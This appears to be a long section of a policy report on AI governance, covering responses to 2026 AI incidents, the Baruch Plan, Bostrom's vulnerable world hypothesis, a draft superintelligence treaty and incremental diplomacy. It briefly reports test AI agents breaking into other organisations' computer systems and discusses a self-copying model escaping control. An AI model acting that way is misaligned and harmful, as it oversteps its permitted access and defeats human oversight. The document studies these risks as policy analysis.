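Rules made in a hurry can also be bad. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. He thinks the desire to punish Germany after the First World War prevailed over expert advice and helped to destabilise Europe. A rushed settlement also tends to favour whoever negotiates it. After the financial crisis, many poorer countries had to live with rules they had little part in writing.

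After a crisis, countries may blame each other instead of cooperating, as they did over Covid-19. This is a serious risk with AI, because a dangerous system can usually be traced to a developer in a particular country. If an American model caused a disaster in China, or the reverse, the injured government might demand compensation or speed up its own programme before it considered a joint limit. Few AI accidents would spread harm as evenly as the financial crisis did.

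The timing objection is the hardest to answer. Governments could write better rules after a reactor accident because it left most of the world intact and the other reactors under their owners' control. Barnett points out that some AI developments would leave no second chance. If a dangerous model that could copy itself escaped and this convinced governments to act, they might agree at once on a ban they could no longer enforce. Waiting for a crisis is reasonable only if the first serious one is survivable and leaves the means of control in place.

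### Responses to the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that leading companies were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. The incidents were serious enough to alarm politicians but much smaller than the crises in the Chatham House study, so they only partly test its argument.

Companies could change their own practices without anyone's permission. Their main steps, both in September, were Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises on outside evaluators and the voluntary White House accord. AP reports that the accord did not rule out future regulation, but that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

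Congress reacted quickly to OpenAI's breach and then slowed down. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee in late November.

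The bill also shows the danger of haste. It covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach that prompted it began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the reporting duty as written would apparently not have applied.

A more carefully prepared measure has not become law either. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced AI, grew out of a draft from June, before the breach. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a Democratic congressman tried to add rules on containing AI models and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. One dispute was over whether federal rules should replace stricter state laws or set a minimum that states could exceed. Having a draft ready saved time, but it did not settle who should have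 the power to regulate.

Other events make it hard to isolate the effect of the incidents. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that senators were negotiating a separate safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the risks. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, the law firm considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain while Trump is president. To protect their own authority, some incoming committee chairs were also lobbying against a special AI panel, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

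The international response was more limited. The United States and China agreed to a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, the US treasury secretary said (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The November agreement concerns a different danger from the one the summer's incidents exposed, and neither agreement limits what companies may build. At a summit that same week, Trump said the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

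| Who responded | Main response | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Outside evaluators and the White House accord | Voluntary |
| US Congress | Bills on shutdown powers, containment and audits | Still under discussion |
| The United States and China | A dialogue, an incident channel and a statement on military decisions | No limits on AI development |

The parties agreed to do less when more of them had to consent. This fits the Chatham House argument reasonably well, because the incidents met few of its conditions. They did not harm the major powers equally, and no international body was ready to take charge. But it is difficult to disprove a theory that explains every failure by saying the crisis was too small or of the wrong kind. A fairer test would be a shock that met all four conditions. If the major powers still adopted nothing binding within two or three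 years, roughly the time they needed to agree on Basel III, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

The measure with the best immediate prospects was stricter export controls. A scandal in the autumn over the relationship between the head of the chip maker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese agent led members of both parties to seek them, and Lau and colleagues report that these members hoped to include them in the year-end defence bill. Better enforcement of export controls is also one of Barnett's proposals for keeping AI controllable, but few people drafting AI safety measures would have predicted that support in Congress would come from worries about China and Nvidia.

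## Proposals to rebuild the international order

Export controls, incident channels and voluntary accords leave each government free to decide which rules on AI it will accept. Some people consider that freedom the main problem. They propose restructuring, which means replacing today's voluntary agreements with a body or treaty that has binding authority over a technology. A state could not escape the rules by declining to join or by leaving, and it could not block the penalty for breaking them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is not binding in this sense because, although it creates legal duties, a state can decline to join it or leave it.

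The proposals take three forms. A world authority with general powers could act on any matter it considered important to security, much as a national government can at home. An international body with authority over one technology would own the dangerous facilities or license their operators, and leave everything else to states. A binding treaty with inspection and sanctions would leave the facilities under national or private control but limit the work done there, and its members would enforce those limits on each other and on non-members.

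The most sweeping proposals had serious supporters after the Second World War. Some leaders and parts of the public considered creating elements of a world government because they thought rival states with atomic bombs were too dangerous, according to Trager (2022) in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*. The philosopher Bertrand Russell warned in 1945 that it was "not enough to make war rare", in a passage quoted in the EA Forum's *vulnerable world hypothesis*. More recent proposals usually concern a single technology.

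### The argument for binding authority

The case for restructuring consists of three claims and a conclusion:

1. Some technologies could cause irreversible harm.
2. One uncontrolled actor might be enough to cause it.
3. Voluntary cooperation will leave some actors uncontrolled.
4. The world therefore needs an authority that can bind everybody.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no ball can be put back once drawn. As an example, he imagines physicists discovering how to make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew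 that beforehand.

Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. There is also no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people and states have many different motives, and a few are willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

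He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade. The world might recover from either, so his hypothesis doesn't require the harm to be irreversible. He chose the lower threshold because he thinks people would accept drastic measures to prevent disasters well short of extinction.

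| Kind of danger | Who would cause it | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | A few individuals or small groups | Policing that stops nearly every attempt, in every country |
| Striking first becomes safe and profitable | Powerful states | An authority that can restrain states |
| A profitable activity does gradual damage | Millions of people, each adding a little | Rules that every state has to enforce |
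| An experiment has an unforeseen catastrophic effect | Researchers with no bad intentions | Caution by the first team and by all those that follow |

The first row shows why one uncontrolled actor could matter so much. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If 8,000 tried and the police stopped 99.9% of attempts, about eight would succeed. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the police would need about a 99.9987% chance of stopping each attempt. Far fewer people would have the skill or persistence that most weapons require, but the hypothesis concerns technologies that require very little of either.

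Only extremely close surveillance could achieve such a rate. Bostrom describes a device with cameras and microphones that everybody would wear around the neck. Software would check the recordings for suspicious activity. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. If a single country refused to monitor its citizens, all the others would still be in danger, so this policing would also need an authority above states.

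His evidence that voluntary cooperation leaves gaps comes mainly from the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and abolishing the weapons would have saved them trillions of dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He adds that negotiators need years to explain an arrangement, agree on its terms and build its institutions, but a dangerous discovery might give them only days. Governments would then need to have the means to respond in place before they knew what the discovery was.

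Someone who accepts this argument might still doubt that more authority is the answer, because better vaccines, air filters and computer security might make an attack survivable. Bostrom favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but he thinks this would only buy time where destruction remains easier than defence.

His argument also has conditions that its supporters sometimes leave out. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. If it is true, the world needs greater powers of policing and global governance to be safe in general. Whether to create them depends on the dangers those powers would pose, which he deliberately does not assess. The conclusion in the list above therefore needs a further claim, that binding authority would prevent more harm than it caused.

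Trager starts from a similar point but proposes something more modest. He expects dangerous technologies to keep appearing, so he wants permanent, well-funded international bodies to monitor them and propose rules, in some cases before a technology exists. Even a small annual risk worries him, because a 1% chance of destruction each year adds up to about 63% over a century and more than 99.99% over a thousand years. The bodies would not necessarily be able to impose their rules, so his proposal falls short of restructuring the international order, though he suggests that the world may need to reopen the more radical discussions of the 1940s. He also observes that arms control rarely limits the powerful. He prefers an arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty for autonomous weapons, with security guarantees for states that give the technology up.

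### The Baruch Plan

Governments came closest to restructuring the international order in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and others, wrote a plan for international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the plan assumed inspections alone would not work, so an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

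Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen negotiator, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise when others were making them. Ownership would also simplify inspection, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be illegal and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

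Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or running an unlicensed project. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto a punishment, so Baruch proposed that no state be allowed to use its veto to protect a violator in atomic matters. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave little time for debate.

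The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. Control would come in stages, beginning with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Soviet Union would reveal its resources early while the United States gave up little and could still abandon the process.

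The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded on 19 June with a draft convention that reversed the order. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, from the National Library of New Zealand, reports that states would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass national laws within six months to punish violations. In August, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that any sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

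| | Baruch's proposal | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen first | Survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | Destruction of all atomic bombs, which only the United States had |
| If the process then broke down | The United States would still have its bombs and would know more about Soviet resources | The United States would have no bombs and little way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any |
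| Who would punish violators | The UN, with no veto for the accused | National courts, and the Security Council with the veto intact |

Each side's plan would have left the other at a disadvantage if it had failed halfway. A compromise on the order of the stages was conceivable, since an official American plan of December 1945 had allowed later stages to begin before earlier ones were complete. But neither side changed its position during six months of debate over the plans, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

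The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the text included the ban on vetoes and that Gromyko was expected to oppose it in the Security Council, which had to consider it next. Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that the council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. The commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and talks stopped in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in August.

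*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames the failure on states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That was one cause, but Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the talks to fail. By mid-1946 the US administration had lost hope, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The public fight over the veto may have mattered least, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would have been the threat of war, which the other powers could have made under any voting rules.

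Nobody built an atomic authority, so the episode provides little evidence about whether one would have worked. It does show that a government with a monopoly on a weapon can adopt, as official policy, a plan to hand the technology over. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to a spectacular new danger and a recent war that had discredited ordinary politics. They warn against applying the lesson directly to AI, because private companies develop it, it is useful throughout the economy, and it has not destroyed a city. But they consider relations between today's great powers less hostile than those of the early Cold War.

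### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed recent proposal is the draft treaty that Scher used when he examined how to verify a research ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute believes that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe before they build it. The agreement would last until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades.

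They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, but few industries would be allowed to run even a 1% risk of killing everybody.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states, and would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

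The main limits apply to training and are based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to produce a model. The coalition would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. People could keep using existing models.

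Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need

10²² / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 million seconds,

or about two weeks, to reach the lower limit, and about four years to reach the upper one. A small unmonitored group could therefore break the rules on approval quickly but would find it slow to train a banned model.

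The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on training obsolete. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the slow end of the range Barnett cites, then after three years a permitted training run could achieve what takes 27 times as much computing power today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have been worth about two years of ordinary progress. The restrictions would exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars, and inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only approved methods.

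Verification would combine chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Members would first restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to states outside the coalition, then use diplomacy and sanctions. If somebody still tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

The draft avoids part of the dispute that divided Baruch and Gromyko, since neither power would have to destroy anything first. But a country that kept its chips could quickly resume training if it abandoned the agreement. The proposal acknowledges this, and says that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but that governments would probably not accept the loss. Penalties are another familiar difficulty, because neither member of a two-power council can outvote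 the other. The agreement would therefore depend on each power's fear of how the other would respond to cheating.

Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they acknowledge several ways it could fail. A new method that needed less computing power could undermine it. A country might stay out, or a member might run a secret project. Leaders might then have to either let that project continue or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so the limits could be too high. They also admit that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

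For that reason, they propose to reach it in stages. Governments would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, and accept more demanding obligations as their concern grew.

### The dangers of concentrated authority

A body strong enough to stop every state from building a weapon might also be strong enough to prevent its own replacement. Bostrom calls such a world order a "single point of failure". If an extreme ideology or a special interest captured the body, no country would remain outside it to show that a better system was possible.

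Suppose an authority cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 4%, but had a 0.2% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. The chance of tyranny would be about 2% over ten years and about 10% over 50. If catastrophe and tyranny were equally bad and the authority's benefit did not grow with time, the authority would be worth the risk for ten years but not for 50. This makes a treaty that ends when its conditions are met easier to defend than a permanent world authority, provided that its members would actually give up their powers.

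Bostrom suggests that safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before a surveillance system could reveal anything. He adds that building a well-designed system in a calm period might prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic. Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing could concentrate power even more, since perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That answer is reasonable if a superintelligence's makers can control it, but Scher and colleagues mainly expect that they could not. In that case, the comparison is between the risk of tyranny and the risk of extinction.

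Legitimacy is a separate objection, because an authority could be effective and well-meaning without having any right to rule. The draft agreement would let two governments set limits for some 190 others, most of which never had a chance to build frontier AI. The stated justification is that the arrangement reflects who has power over AI, that the council could admit more members, and that countries would get security and access to AI infrastructure in return. These are good reasons for other states to comply, but they do not give those states a say. Bostrom acknowledges that an arrangement could be safe without being legitimate. In theory, a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would satisfy his argument.

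The benefits lost to restrictions depend heavily on how long the restrictions last. The Baruch Plan would have required its authority to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy, whereas the AI draft would stop general-purpose systems from improving, possibly for decades. The draft emphasises that existing models and specialised tools would remain, but accepts that the world would forgo some useful capabilities. Some patients might miss out on cures that a better system would have helped to find. That sacrifice is easy to justify if the chance of catastrophe is close to 10%, but probably not if it is one in a million.

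Enforcement could also start the kind of conflict that the authority was meant to prevent. Sanctions or sabotage might stop a small country's project at a tolerable risk. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state might lead to war, particularly if its government did not believe that AI was dangerous and saw the attack as an attempt to keep the country weak. Supporters reply that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, and that a credible threat of force might never have to be carried out. Both replies are strongest when the target government also believes that AI is dangerous. Bostrom mentions that a global authority might keep its own nuclear weapons to deter violators, which would make it even more important who controlled the authority.

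### Infeasible now or undesirable

The lack of political support is a reason to expect that restructuring will not happen soon, but not a reason to think it would be bad. The other objections, by contrast, would apply even if every government were ready to sign.

People often confuse the objection that these proposals are out of reach with the objection that they are dangerous, but the two have different practical implications. Someone who thinks the superintelligence agreement is desirable but out of reach should work on verification, draft treaties and persuasion, so that the agreement is ready if opinion changes. Someone who thinks a world authority would probably become a tyranny should be glad that it is out of reach, and wary of steps that bring it closer. Karl Popper's criticism of wholesale reform belongs with the second position, since it concerns the damage a sweeping plan can do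 when it goes wrong.

The more serious objection also differs among the three forms. A general world authority is both very unlikely and hard to reverse. The Baruch Plan would have given an international body great power over one industry, but rivalry stopped the plan before anyone could see how the body would use that power. The superintelligence agreement is narrower, and opponents who accept its estimate of the risk may object mainly that the United States and China won't sign. Those who reject the estimate will also think the agreement undesirable.

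People who disagree about the final goal can still agree on many of the first steps. The transparency measures at the start of Scher and colleagues' plan are similar in kind to the US–China incident channel. Bostrom recommends starting with partial solutions in the areas where a black ball seems most likely. His examples include stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers, better tracking of materials and equipment, and protection for whistleblowers. Anyone who wants safer DNA orders can support stricter customer checks without favouring a world authority.

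The agreement weakens when a first step is useful mainly as preparation for a later one. Customer checks reduce risk immediately, even if nothing follows. A worldwide register of AI chips would do less by itself, but it would make a later limit on training much easier to enforce. For that reason, supporters of a limit would value the register and opponents might resist it. The problem is more acute with surveillance systems. Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving most of its powers unused, but he concedes that a later government could switch them on.

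## The argument for smaller changes

An incremental change is a limited change that works within existing institutions and that governments can revise after trying it. It can appeal both to people who think a binding world authority is unachievable and to people who think one would be dangerous.

### Four ways to make an agreement smaller

Negotiators can include fewer parties, cover fewer subjects, choose a weaker legal form or set a shorter duration.

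| Way of making it smaller | Obstacle it reduces | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parties | Consent, because fewer governments can block the text | Coverage of outsiders, who may free-ride or take over the restricted activity, and their say in the rules |
| Fewer subjects | Opposition at home, and the secrets that inspections would expose | The chance to trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another |
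| Weaker legal form | Approval by parliaments, and the fear of being stuck with a bad rule | Credibility, especially after a change of government |
| Shorter duration | Bargaining, because less depends on the terms | Reasons to invest in complying, and the future benefits that a cheat would lose |

The best size for an agreement depends on the problem. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of approving an agreement, independently of the others. The two leading countries account for 70% of a harmful activity, and the top ten for 95%. A two-country agreement has an 81% chance of approval, so on average it would cover about 57% of the activity. A ten-country agreement has only a 35% chance and would cover about 33% on average. The smaller agreement is better if the harm depends on the total amount of the activity, as with emissions. But if one uncontrolled laboratory could cause a disaster,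 covering 70% of the activity might achieve very little.

An agreement can be small in one respect and demanding in others. The Montreal Protocol covered one group of chemicals, but every country joined and industries had to stop making those chemicals. The 1987 missile treaty had two main parties and covered one class of weapon, yet it was binding, had no end date and put inspectors outside a missile factory. In 1972 the same two powers froze their numbers of missile launchers for only five years while they tried to negotiate a more permanent agreement. The New Delhi declaration on AI is large in most respects, with 91 endorsers and seven themes, but it requires almost nothing because its legal form is so weak.

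### Popper and Lindblom on limited steps

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known defence of limited reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "Utopian engineering", which means rebuilding a society from a blueprint of the ideal one, with "piecemeal engineering", which means looking for the most urgent evils and trying to remedy them one at a time.

Popper argued that if a reform of one institution fails, the damage is limited and the government can usually correct it. A government that changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result, so it learns little from its failures. It also has to suppress complaints to keep to its plan, and so loses a way of finding out what is going wrong. And people who disagree about the ideal society can often agree that a particular evil, such as mass unemployment, needs fixing.

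Popper was writing about totalitarian government, and the piecemeal reform he described in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) could be as large as constitutional reform. His argument depends on whether people can find out that a measure is failing and then change it. American officials can raise the 50-nucleotide threshold for screening DNA orders if it produces too many false alarms. A world authority that could prevent its own replacement would be much harder to correct.

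The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion by looking at how officials work. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he observed that textbooks told officials to rank their goals, list every option and pick the one that served those goals best. Nobody has the time or knowledge to do this for a complicated problem. Officials instead compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, choose one, see what happens and adjust. Lindblom called this method "successive limited comparisons".

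With smaller changes, people can also agree on a policy without agreeing on its aim. Lindblom's example was the extension of old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals supported it because they wanted a stronger welfare state, and conservatives supported it because it would reduce trade unions' demands for private pensions. Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements work the same way.

Lindblom admitted that officials who consider only small departures from current policy can miss an excellent option further from it. Yehezkel Dror, another scholar of policymaking, argued in 1964 that the method works only when existing policy is fairly satisfactory and when both the problem and the means of dealing with it change slowly. Nuclear safety met the last two conditions reasonably well, but frontier AI does not, because last year's experience may be a poor guide to next year's systems.

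Popper's argument has a related limit. Small steps limit the harm governments do by acting wrongly, but doing too little is also a mistake. If a dangerous model escaped because governments had tried only modest measures, they might have no chance to adjust.

### Where effort should go first

Popper and Lindblom explain why a limited step can be good policy. To show that diplomats and campaigners should work on limited steps before anything larger takes a further argument:

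1. A comprehensive agreement is unlikely soon.
2. Some limited agreements are worth having even if nothing follows from them.
3. Effort is scarce.
4. Effort should therefore go first to those limited agreements.

Few observers dispute the first premise for AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Mandatory DNA screening supports the second premise, since it would make some attacks harder whatever else governments did. The third is true of leaders' attention and of the few people who understand both treaties and the technology.

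An unlikely agreement can still be worth pursuing if it would achieve enough, so the case for smaller steps depends on both the chance of success and the size of the benefit. Suppose a comprehensive agreement has a 2% chance of success and would bring a benefit of 100. Its expected benefit is 0.02 × 100 = 2. If the same effort could instead fund five limited steps, each with a 40% chance of bringing a benefit of 3, their total expected benefit would be 5 × 0.4 × 3 = 6. In this example, the limited steps are the better choice.

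This comparison assumes that every step helps by itself. Some measures, such as a register of AI chips and a limit on training, work mainly in combination. The next table shows what happens if the steps bring no benefit until a certain number have succeeded, assuming that each succeeds or fails independently.

| Successes needed before any step helps | Expected benefit of the five steps | Expected benefit of the comprehensive agreement |
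|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2 |

If four steps have to succeed, the comprehensive agreement becomes the better choice.

Pursuing the large aim can also make the small ones easier to achieve. A campaign to halt AI development might make compulsory testing look moderate to governments that would otherwise have rejected it. If such a campaign gave each of the five steps a 30% chance of success without any separate effort, it would be worth 2 + 5 × 0.3 × 3 = 6.5, slightly more than working on the steps directly. Something like this happened with nuclear tests, when years of talks on a complete ban ended in 1963 with a ban on tests everywhere except underground.

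The effort each step takes also matters. Five agreements may need five sets of negotiators and five votes in parliament. If each smaller agreement took as much effort as the comprehensive one, it would return 1.2 for that effort, while the comprehensive one would return 2.

The most serious disagreement is about the figure of 100 for the benefit of a halt. Somebody who expects unrestricted AI development to end in human extinction would put it far higher. At 300, a 2% chance is worth as much as all five steps, so a person can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. But nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance, and at 0.2% the benefit would have to be 3,000 to match the five steps.

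The argument is therefore strongest for steps that help immediately, cost little and do not depend on each other. It is also about where the next hour of work should go, not where all of it should go. Once several experienced teams are working on DNA screening, another may add less than the first team to draft a larger treaty would.

### Many overlapping agreements

Governments that take many limited steps end up with a regime complex, a loose set of overlapping agreements and institutions with no single body in charge. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor, used the term for climate policy and placed it halfway between one comprehensive treaty and a set of unconnected arrangements. Besides the UN climate talks, the climate regime complex included the Montreal Protocol, development banks, meetings of the largest emitters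 and deals between pairs of countries.

States had built this patchwork because their interests differed and they were unsure what cuts would cost or whether others would make them. Keohane and Victor saw advantages in it, since one part can make progress while another is stuck, and governments can write different rules for different problems. Its main weakness is that nobody has to make the parts fit together. States and companies can choose whichever body asks least of them, a practice known as forum shopping, and a problem that none of the bodies covers may remain uncovered.

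*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes the arrangements for AI as a weak regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping bodies with few links between them. The G7's work on AI drew on that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, but most bodies work separately. At least four write technical standards for AI, so companies can choose whichever body's standards suit them best. Broad principles do little to restrain anyone. All G20 members endorsed fairness in AI, but the EU planned to ban some uses of facial recognition while China permitted systems that recognise ethnicity. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by the time of the paper fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put it into practice.

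Roberts and colleagues would still rather strengthen these bodies than create an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They expect a central agency's mandate to become outdated quickly, and think the agency would need unprecedented powers to deal with everything from biased hiring software to weapons. They also argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology. That is true of AI in general but doubtful for the largest models, since so few companies can make the chips these models need.

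Roberts and colleagues would instead have existing bodies share information, align their goals and settle conflicts between their rules. An expert body would give them common evidence to work from. The paper suggests the OECD as a stopgap, perhaps at the request of the G20, which has already delegated international tax work to the OECD. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that countries outside the OECD might ignore its advice, that participants in a regime complex can shirk or break promises, and that small campaign groups cannot afford to attend every forum.

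Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as their main precedent. After the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed to produce a strong treaty, attention moved to national pledges, cities and companies. This shows that useful work can continue after central talks fail, but it is weaker evidence that such work is enough. Roberts and colleagues also accept that states compete more fiercely over AI than over climate policy.

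### Clubs

A club is a more demanding arrangement among fewer countries. The economist William Nordhaus proposed one in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would commit to a minimum domestic carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on the carbon emitted in making each product, so customs officials would not have to calculate those emissions.

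The tariff is meant to make staying out cost more than joining. In Nordhaus's model of the world economy, voluntary agreements without penalties produced almost no real cuts in emissions. A tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring most regions into a club with a modest carbon price. Small tariffs did not work for much higher carbon prices, because countries would rather pay the tariff than join.

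A club's main weakness is that it needs members with enough economic weight to make the penalty hurt and enough resolve to impose it. Outsiders may retaliate, so an unsuccessful club could leave its members with a trade war as well as the original problem. A general tariff of this kind would also probably require changes to world trade law.

An AI club could offer its members advanced chips, access to leading models or early warning of security flaws, and withhold them from others. That might influence a middle power, but it would have much less effect on China or the United States, whose restraint matters most. China is already building its own chip industry, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after Washington tightened its chip restrictions in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A club that included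 both powers could put pressure on almost everyone else, but they would first have to agree on its rules.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has tried a different kind of small measure, one with a huge membership but no power to make rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI.

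The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise what research has found about AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without telling governments what to do. The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss the panel's findings and their own experience. The Assembly planned the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue's co-chairs can summarise the discussion, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue can adopt rules, so nothing they had produced by December 2026 could bind a government or a company.

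This modest design helped the two bodies get started, since the Assembly created them without a vote. Consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. The divided committee vote that November showed that countries disagreed even about the UN's role in discussing civilian AI.

Roberts and colleagues thought a UN body would be the best source of shared expertise, but they were too pessimistic in doubting that governments could create one. The UN now has an AI panel. Their other concern, that AI lacks the decades of international scientific cooperation on which the UN's climate panel was built, is harder to dismiss. The AI panel also depends on companies for much of the evidence about the newest systems. It could still help poorer countries, many of which have no institute of their own to test a company's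 claims.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The dialogue on AI between the United States and China is small in nearly every way. It has two parties, leaves out the most contentious subjects, and binds neither side. Its first year shows that negotiators have much to settle even in a measure this small.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" and gave a more specific aim, to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao suggested handling disputes over chip exports in separate meetings so they would not spoil the atmosphere.

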